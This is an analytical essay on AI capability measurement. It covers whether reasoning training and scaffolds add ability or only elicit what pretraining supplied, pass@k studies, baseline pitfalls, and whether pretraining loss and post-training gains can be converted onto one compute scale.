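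Reinforcement learning also seems to work better on larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones learned more efficiently, though the advantage levelled off with size. Forethought thinks the gain from reasoning training probably grows with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from rewards. However, it finds no conclusive evidence of this in frontier models.

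The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five strong models write scaffolds to help two weaker models answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini from 48.8 to 75.0 percent and Gemini-3.5-flash from 76.1 to 87.1 percent. Gemini-3.5-flash gained about two fifths as much as GPT-5.4-mini in percentage points but about two thirds as much in log-odds, so part of the difference arises because it started closer to the maximum score. On two of the four benchmarks, where Gemini-3.5-flash already did well, the scaffolds lowered its score.

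*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds a similar narrowing in software engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The narrowing is still large when measured in log-odds, but the survey compares fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which by itself makes a narrow range more likely.

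The results of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did not support its prediction, made before data collection, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On the harder tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the choice moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and that of the smaller Sonnet 4.6 by 22. These figures exclude runs that hit a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the differences are 14 and 10 points, compared with 20 for Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the differences may not come entirely from how the scaffolds organise the work.

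### The ceiling argument

Enhancements can also improve a weak model only so far. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that made GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, the total gain for GPT-2 on that task must be below 10,000, roughly the ratio between the two models' training compute, however many techniques people invent. A yearly trend in gains from new techniques therefore can't continue indefinitely for an old model.

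The limit depends on what counts as an enhancement. Some of the scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' experiment got a perfect score on one of the four benchmarks by handling much of the reasoning in ordinary code, so the model's own ability hardly mattered. Repeated sampling with a reliable checker could also get past the limit in principle. But if GPT-2 wrote a correct program once in a billion attempts, solving a problem would take about a billion times the inference compute of a single attempt, and Lifland and colleagues allow an enhancement to use at most 100 times the original.

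## Whether post-training adds ability or brings out what pretraining supplied

How far enhancements can improve a model depends partly on whether they add new abilities or bring out ones it already has. A pretrained model may be able to solve a problem but seldom do so, because it answers in the wrong format, stops too early or starts with a poor approach. Post-training that makes it succeed more often in such cases is called elicitation. Post-training might also teach the model to do something it could not do before, however many times it tried.

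What a compute-equivalent gain means depends on whether post-training elicits ability or creates it. If it only elicits ability, part of the gain reflects how poorly researchers tested the model before post-training, and a better prompt for that model would shrink the gain. Pretraining would also still set the limit, because post-training could add nothing more once the model reliably did everything pretraining made possible. If post-training creates ability, capability could keep growing even if pretraining stopped improving.

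### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test compares a base model, before reasoning training, with the trained version, giving both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If attempts are independent, a base model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a pass@100 of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4 percent. Reasoning training might raise the model's success rate on this problem to 60 percent but lower it on a second problem from 1 percent to zero.

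| | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 100 attempts | Trained, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 5% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Second problem | 1% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 30% | 81% | 50% |

Training made the model ten times as accurate, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets 100 attempts. If training had taught the model to solve problems that the base model couldn't, the trained model would stay ahead however many attempts each got.

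Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, starting from models that already had some post-training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

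Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they checked only two problems. They conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. With distillation, by contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$, so pass@k can detect new ability.

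The training method makes this result plausible. A problem on which every attempt fails gives the model nothing to learn from, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems most need new ways of reasoning. A model can also lose ability during training, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains with a simple theoretical model in which training settles on a wrong approach before a rare correct one appears among the attempts.

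Newer experiments show the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

### The gain shrinks as attempts increase

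Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured Qwen3-4B's pass@k on 120 AIME competition problems before and after reinforcement learning. They also tested the base Qwen3-8B, so the results can be converted into compute. If Qwen's developer pretrained both sizes on the same amount of text, pretraining the larger one took about twice the compute.

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | Compute-equivalent gain |
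|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | above 2 |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | above 2 |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | above 2 |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 1.8 |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 1.0 |

With one attempt, the training was worth as much as doubling the pretraining compute. With 256, it was worth nothing, while the larger base model was still well ahead. The trained model's answers were also twice as long, averaging about 6,500 tokens against 3,250. At equal numbers of tokens, its 64 attempts compare with the base model's 128, and the advantage has already gone. (These gains are far below Epoch AI's 10 for OpenAI's models, but this was a short training run on a small model.)

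Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement in pass@1. With 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5 percent of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had therefore produced useful token choices whose benefit doesn't show in the trained model's pass@256, because its answers had also become less varied. The experiment doesn't establish whether those choices were new, since the base model might have made them in some other attempt.

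### Lucky guesses

Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@1024 does not necessarily mean that the model can reason its way to the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every number of attempts per problem, $k$, up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a test with many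 physics problems.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution. On the AIME, 5 of 6 did, after they set aside one ambiguous case. That sample is very small, and guessing matters most on this benchmark. But they found the same crossover in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests and lucky guesses are almost impossible, so guessing can explain part of the base models' recovery on the AIME but very little of it in code.

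*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. If that share is 20 percent, a problem solved only by an occasional lucky answer no longer counts.

### Problems the base model never solves

Another reply is that most experiments stop training too soon. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, continued reinforcement learning for much longer and reported progress on puzzles that the starting model handled poorly. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the resulting model on 115 high-school competition problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. With the same number of attempts, the two versions solved 7.8 and 9.6 percent. Another model trained by reinforcement learning solved 21 percent of the problems its own starting model had failed, and two models distilled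 from stronger ones solved 59 and 66 percent.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every solved problem as an expansion of ability, which is too generous. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 36 percent chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, and a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. Labiad and colleagues found that a second round of 128 attempts yielded solutions to 19 percent of the problems missed in the first. Rates below 10 percent could come entirely from this effect, but the rates for the distilled models are harder to explain that way.

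The best evidence for new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old computer game in which the player builds factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A version of Qwen3-4B that could already follow instructions solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs produced no improvement. Sun and colleagues then tried first rewarding the share of test cases a program passed, and later switching to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved every test problem.

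*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that algorithms of this family can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Partial credit avoids this limit because the model can learn from programs that are only partly right. The 12,800 failures are also compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 4,000, so the base model may have had some ability already. But a model that goes from that rate to succeeding nearly every time has gained an ability in any sense that matters to a user. The gain was narrow, however. In Sun and colleagues' tests of transfer, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

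Whether post-training adds ability or brings out what pretraining supplied seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained one model on two component skills, recalling facts from memory and using facts in the prompt, and trained another directly on the combined task. After reinforcement learning on the combined task, the first model still outperformed its earlier version when both were allowed many attempts, but the second had no such lead after 32 attempts.

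Agents may have more to gain, because they can use the results of one search to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a Qwen model to answer questions that need two linked searches. With 64 attempts at each question, it solved 81 of 100, compared with 77 before training. Zhai and colleagues present this as a real expansion of the model's ability, but the difference comes from five questions gained and one lost. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

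### What a rare success is worth

A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who has a reliable way to check its answers. Most users judge a model's ability largely by how reliably it solves problems.

Reliability also changes what a model can do on long tasks. Suppose a task has 40 steps and the base model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 98 percent, the model completes the task 45 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it needed too many attempts to complete the task for repeated sampling to be practical. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that training can create a new ability by making a model combine existing skills reliably, even if the training teaches no new knowledge.

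The boundary between elicitation and new ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts one allows. For small open models with short training runs on mathematics, most of the improvement is elicitation. Sun and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can do more when partial credit is available. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the limits of frontier models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

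### Training on one example or on random rewards

If reasoning training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the model should need very little information to improve. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports an extreme case on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 24.6 points. Training on a single example raised it by 21.4, rewarding only wrong answers by 21.2, and rewarding answers at random by 15.8.

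The gains from random rewards did not replicate widely. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's improvement largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower scores considerably, and that the training algorithm mattered.

Memorisation is one explanation. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

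Memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated problems, and trained OLMo 2 from several points in its pretraining. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved only with correct rewards, while those from the final stage, which used more task-focused text, sometimes improved a great deal with random rewards. Average gains were much smaller. In one set of 16 runs, the best went from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average improvement was 4.5 points.

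Two OLMo versions both started at 3.5 percent, but training with correct rewards raised one to 8.5 percent and the other to 55 percent in their best runs. Pretraining had prepared the second model for further training in a way its starting score did not reflect. A compute-equivalent gain measured on one pretrained model may therefore not apply to another, even if both start with the same score.

### Which plain model to compare with

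Some of the apparent improvement from random rewards may come from a baseline that was measured too low. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that most of seven popular reinforcement learning papers under-reported the starting model's score. In the random-reward experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49 percent on MATH-500, while other evaluations of the same model gave about 64 percent. Such differences can come from the prompt, the sampling settings or the way a program reads the answer. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored above 80 percent on the full MATH test set, from which MATH-500 is drawn.

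With correct rewards, the trained model reached about 74 percent. If plain models gained 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute (a made-up rate), the compute-equivalent gain would depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Plain model | Score | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, as first tested | 49% | about 300 |
| Raw, with better prompt and settings | 64% | 10 |
| Instruction-tuned | above 80% | below 0.3 |

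The middle row assumes that better settings would not have helped the trained model. A commenter on the post objected that better settings might add about 15 points to both models, which would leave the gain at about 300. Settling this would require testing both models under the same conditions, but the post's writers knew of no released copies of the trained models.

The raw model with a default prompt is the weakest baseline because improvements in formatting and instruction-following then count as part of the gain, as they partly did in METR's comparison with raw GPT-4. The baseline prompt also affects pass@k results. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no worked examples, which probably lowered the models' scores at small $k$ and made training look more useful there.

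Giving the raw model its best prompt removes from the measured gain any improvement a user could have had by prompting alone, but nobody knows when to stop looking for a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B begin every answer with "Alright", as its trained version did. This raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the improvement from training. Against that baseline, the gain of 2 falls to about 1.6. But they found the word by looking at the trained model, and someone with only the raw model might never have tried it. Rules that inserted "Wait", another habit of the trained model, made the raw model much less accurate.

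An instruction-tuned model is the natural baseline for measuring what reasoning training would add to an existing assistant. The measured gain is smallest against this baseline because instruction tuning has already elicited much of the model's ability, and current instruction-tuned models may include reasoning training too.

The best way to isolate what reasoning training contributes is to compare the trained model with the exact model it started from, using the best available prompt and the same scoring. Researchers should also report pass@k for both models, to show how much of the gain remains when each gets several attempts. The models on the baseline curve should be prompted and scored the same way, because a curve fitted to badly prompted raw models will give the wrong compute for a well-prompted one, even if the scores are accurate.

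## Whether pretraining and post-training gains lie on one scale

Even with the right baseline, a compute-equivalent gain describes only the test on which researchers measured it. But people who quote one usually mean that a model with reasoning training is like one trained with, say, ten times the compute, including on tasks nobody has tried. That is true only if pretraining and post-training move models along the same scale.

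### What one scale would require

One scale would require three things:

1. The gain exists for every task, so some amount of training compute would bring a plain model to the enhanced model's score.
2. The gain is about the same on every task.
3. Two systems with the same total (training compute multiplied by all the gains) perform alike wherever anyone tests them.

Suppose one developer trains a plain model with $10^{25}$ FLOP. Another trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP and adds reasoning training with a gain of 10. Both models then count as $10^{25}$ FLOP, so on one scale they should do equally well at algebra, translation and recalling obscure facts. If the plain model wins on facts and the other wins at algebra, no single number can describe both models. This test needs only the models' scores, not a baseline curve.

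Even plain models don't strictly pass this test when compared with each other. For the same compute, a developer who pretrains on more code may get a model that is better at programming and worse at translation. The requirements can therefore hold only approximately, and the important question is whether post-training changes a model's pattern of strengths much more than ordinary differences in pretraining data do.

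### The argument for separate dimensions

The case against one scale has four premises:

1. Post-training improves some tasks a great deal and others hardly at all.
2. More pretraining does not produce the same pattern.
3. A plain model of any size fails at some tasks that an enhanced model can do.
4. These differences are large enough to matter.

Reasoning models far exceed the earlier trend in competition mathematics but do little better at guessing where a photo was taken, which is good evidence that reasoning training improves scores unevenly. This doesn't prove that the compute-equivalent gains are uneven, because pretraining also improves scores unevenly. Suppose reasoning training adds 30 points in mathematics and 3 in geography, while ten times the pretraining compute adds 20 points in mathematics and 2 in geography. The compute-equivalent gain is then $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, in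 both subjects.

To show that pretraining produces a different pattern, a study therefore needs to measure both the improvement on each task and the slope, which is how quickly performance on that task rises with training compute. Few studies have both. Davidson and colleagues' analysis of Minerva does, and it found compute-equivalent gains from 5 to 1,700 for the same fine-tuning. The largest gains are the least reliable, because they came from the tasks where baseline performance rose most slowly with compute.

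The claim about impossible tasks is true of agents that need a browser or a robot, for which the gain over a bare model is undefined. But this is mostly because the bare model lacks access to those tools, so the comparison usually makes sense once both systems have them.

Most of the disagreement is over the last premise. Someone who defends a single scale can accept the other three and reply that models that do well on one test mostly do well on others. If a single factor explains most of the differences between models, one figure for a gain could still be useful even if it is slightly wrong for every task, just as a car's average fuel consumption is useful although few journeys match it.

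### Equal loss, unequal capability

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He thinks other techniques mostly harness what pretraining produces, which would make loss the basic quantity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

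These losses use natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of $e^{0.904}$, or about 2.5. OpenAI measured them on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a similar division of labour, in which pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply that knowledge. He adds that loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, although he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

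In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, citing a set of models with nearly the same loss but very different capability. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines internal and external benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

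| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared. Among OpenAI's models, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude models gain 10.5 points with no change in loss.

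SemiAnalysis reports that o1 and o3 are built on GPT-4o, which would explain why all three have about the same loss. The comparison is still useful because it holds pretraining nearly constant and shows how much capability changed anyway.

Kaplan's figures show that loss alone can't measure a finished model's capability. They don't contradict Pachocki's claim about harnessing, which concerns where ability comes from. Reinforcement learning could add 22 points by bringing out abilities GPT-4o had gained in pretraining, and the experiments on small models suggest that much of its effect comes from this.

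The figures also don't settle whether pretraining and post-training gains lie on one scale. Reinforcement learning may have given o3 the same strengths and weaknesses as a plain model with much more pretraining. An index score can't show whether it did, because it reduces those strengths and weaknesses to one number.

The two routes must give different results on text prediction, though. OpenAI reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news. A plain model with enough pretraining to match o1 on the index would therefore still predict text better than o1 does. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot to predict text, so a defender of one scale can treat this as a harmless exception as long as nothing people want from a model depends on the same ability.

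### Converting o1's lead into pretraining loss

Kaplan's figures also make it possible to estimate what reinforcement learning was worth in units of loss. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model. Between them, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. If that step shows what lower loss buys, each point takes 0.0028 of loss. The loss that a plain model would need to match o1 is

$$0.904 - 15.5 \times 0.0028 \approx 0.861$$

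The same calculation gives 0.842 for o3.

Going from loss to training compute takes another curve, which OpenAI has not published. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, and that plot is what the conversion lacks. One can skip the loss and use the index directly. If GPT-4.5 took $m$ times as much compute as GPT-4o, and the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then o1's gain is

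$$m^{15.5/10} = m^{1.55}$$

With $m$ at 5 the gain is about 12, and with $m$ at 10 it is about 35. Both are within Epoch AI's estimated range for reasoning training. But $m$ is a guess, and the calculation attributes all of the improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to compute.

The figure of 0.861 is fragile because it depends on a single pair of models. Other pairs give very different rates.

| Step | Fall in loss | Rise in index | Points per 0.01 of loss | Loss needed to match o1 |
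|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.861 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.141 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 0.824 |

(The index scores in the top row are Epoch AI's, and the others are Anthropic's.) The unreleased model OpenAI had in November 2026 has a loss of about 0.73. Depending on the pair, o1's reinforcement learning was equivalent to either a modest improvement in pretraining or all of OpenAI's pretraining progress over the following two years.

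The last row is also a check on the rate from GPT-4.5. At 3.6 points per 0.01, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points by itself. The index rose by 27, and some of that presumably came from further reinforcement learning. Lower loss added fewer points in 2026 than the rate from GPT-4.5 would imply, unless later post-training had become less effective. If reinforcement learning contributed to the rise, the rate for loss alone is below 1.9 points per 0.01, and a plain model would need a loss below 0.824 to match o1.

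Uncertainty in the index matters just as much. In Epoch AI's version, GPT-4o scores 129.8, o1 scores 142.3 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, with an interval for GPT-4.5 from 131.4 to 139.3. Moving only GPT-4.5 within its interval changes the estimated loss from 0.867 to 0.68, which is lower than any loss OpenAI has reported. The estimate is this sensitive because the conversion divides by the difference between two uncertain scores, which is only 1.5 points at one end of the interval.

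The losses may also not be directly comparable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that a developer can change the measured loss without harming the model's eventual performance, for instance by reducing the learning rate differently at the end of training. A difference of 0.028 between two models could partly reflect such changes.

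Kaplan also points out that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute now reflects capability far less well than loss does. Anyone stating a gain in compute therefore has to specify which pretraining methods the plain model uses. Otherwise "ten times the compute" could mean ten times with 2024 methods or with 2026 methods, which would produce very different models.

### Progress at a fixed loss

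Comparing many models instead of a few pairs separates pretraining gains from post-training gains more reliably. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) does this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can run the base versions on the same text instead of relying on each company's own measurements.

Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences in how they split it into tokens. He then fitted the capability score of the finished model as

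$$\text{index} = a - b\,L + 6.9\,t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss and $t$ is the release date in years. At a fixed loss, the index rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improve by 13.3 points a year in total. Models at a fixed loss therefore improve 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent.

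The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, and changes little whether the test text is code, web pages or a mixture. This helps answer the objection to OpenAI's figures that newer models predict code better because they train on more of it.

The release date stands in for everything that improved apart from loss. That includes reinforcement learning, but also longer answers, training on the outputs of stronger models, and more practice on problems like those in the benchmarks. Loss also tended to fall over the same period, so with only 19 models it is hard to separate its effect from that of release date. All 19 are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the gain from plain models to reasoning ones. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

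Epoch AI's data on closed and open models together are roughly consistent with a half share. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year overall, and by 6 among non-reasoning models. This comparison is rougher because developers have had less incentive to improve non-reasoning models.

The formula also assumes that a year of better post-training adds the same number of points whatever the base model's loss. In chess, however, Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. If language models behave the same way, the 6.9 is an average over the base models that developers used, and would differ for a much weaker or stronger one.

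OpenAI's recent models are harder to fit on one scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the GPT-4.5 rate of 3.6 index points per 0.01 of loss, the faster decline would add 56 index points a year. No capability index has risen nearly that fast or shown a break in its trend at that time.

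Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation from three METR researchers, published as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. The indices let models write as much as they need, so better use of tokens can raise a score while loss stays flat, as happened at OpenAI before 2026. If later progress came mostly from lower loss and less from better use of tokens, the total could rise steadily through both periods.

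Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but doubtful.

Ivanov's formula and METR's hypothesis both need two quantities to predict one score, which is good evidence that pretraining loss is not the only input that matters. This does not show that capability itself has two dimensions, because a single number could still describe the finished models if lower loss and better use of tokens improve every task in the same proportions. Testing this requires scores on separate tasks.

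### Why one factor can fit so well

Statistical studies of benchmark scores do find one dominant factor. Ho and colleagues' median correlation of 0.73 gives an idea of its size. If every pair among their 17 benchmarks had that correlation, the share of the variation that one factor could explain would be

$$\frac{1 + 16 \times 0.73}{17} \approx 0.75$$

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar share in about 100 public models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three explained about 97 percent. The first was close to an average over all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third emphasised programming.

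Within a family of models, these components rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This supports converting between compute and capability, but at a different rate for each family, because some families used compute more efficiently than others. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning training.

Ho and colleagues' method can't discover a second factor by itself, because its formula contains only one capability per model. A version with two would be

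$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1 C_1 + \alpha_2 C_2 - \delta)}}$$

where $C_1$ might be what a model has learned from text and $C_2$ how well it reasons, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are how much a benchmark depends on each, and $\delta$ sets its difficulty. Suppose every developer increases both together, so that $C_2 = kC_1$. The exponent then contains

$$(\alpha_1 + k\alpha_2)\,C_1 - \delta$$

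which has the same form as the formula with a single capability. The fit would be perfect, and it would show only that developers had always increased the two in the same proportion. It would not show what happens when a developer increases one alone.

Up to 2024, developers tended to increase everything together, so larger models also had newer data, better fine-tuning and more careful testing. OpenAI then added a great deal of reinforcement learning while its models' loss barely changed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity into its models at once. If so, OpenAI's models are a natural experiment in changing one input at a time, and they are better evidence on whether the gains lie on one scale than many models whose inputs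 all increased together.

So far, the experiment counts against putting pretraining and post-training gains on one scale. If a single factor drove scores on every benchmark, progress should have sped up on all of them, but Epoch AI's limited data show no acceleration on WeirdML.

A large share of explained variation is also a weaker defence than it seems. Epoch AI's scores range from about 82, for a small open model from 2023, to 154, for the best model of late 2025. Against such a spread, a 5-point departure on one kind of task looks like noise. But in the Llama 3.1 family, a tenfold increase in training compute was worth only about 7 points, so 5 points are worth

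$$10^{5/7} \approx 5$$

If a model is 5 points better at mathematics than its index would predict and 5 points worse at recalling facts, its compute-equivalent gain is about 27 times as large in mathematics as in factual recall. A single statistical factor could therefore explain 80 percent of the differences between all models and still give a very poor estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from one enhancement on one task.

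The index can compare models that took different tests only if a single capability determines every test score. If two capabilities matter, a model's index score depends on which tests it took. If newer benchmarks require more reasoning than older ones, the index would gradually measure reasoning more and knowledge less, and part of the apparent gain from reasoning training would come from the choice of tests.

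### One scale, a local conversion or several numbers

If pretraining and post-training gains lie on one scale, a compute-equivalent gain of 10 means the same thing everywhere, and forecasters can multiply it by training compute and treat the result like any other amount of compute. Epoch AI relies on a milder form of this assumption when it uses its index to divide progress between larger training runs and better software. That division is sensible for explaining progress on the index, but questionable for predicting performance on tasks unlike those in the index.

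The second position accepts a conversion only for small changes to an existing model on a fixed set of tasks. If $S$ is a score and $R$ is reinforcement-learning compute, then for small changes

$$\Delta S \approx b\,\Delta \log_{10} C + r\,\Delta \log_{10} R$$

and $r/b$ is the rate at which one kind of compute can replace the other. Ord's estimate for o1 and o3 amounts to a rate of one third. A developer could use such a rate to decide where to spend the next 10 percent of a budget, even if pretraining and reinforcement learning improve quite different abilities, because the developer has already chosen which score to improve. The rate would need measuring again after a large change, as the three rates for OpenAI's losses show.

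The third position is to report a separate gain for each kind of task instead of a single number. In an invented example, a researcher would report a gain of 30 in mathematics, 3 in general knowledge and 1 in locating photos. Someone forecasting the effect on a particular job would then use the gains for the tasks that make up that job. This describes a model better but takes more data, since each gain needs its own baseline curve. Researchers also don't agree on how many numbers would be enough. Ruan and colleagues needed three for older models, and the METR note has two.

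For reasoning training, the evidence fits a local conversion into training compute for small changes and several conversion factors for large ones. A single universal factor fits poorly because the improvement varies so much between mathematics and other tasks. It is still unclear how much the gains differ after accounting for how steeply each task's baseline performance rises with training compute.

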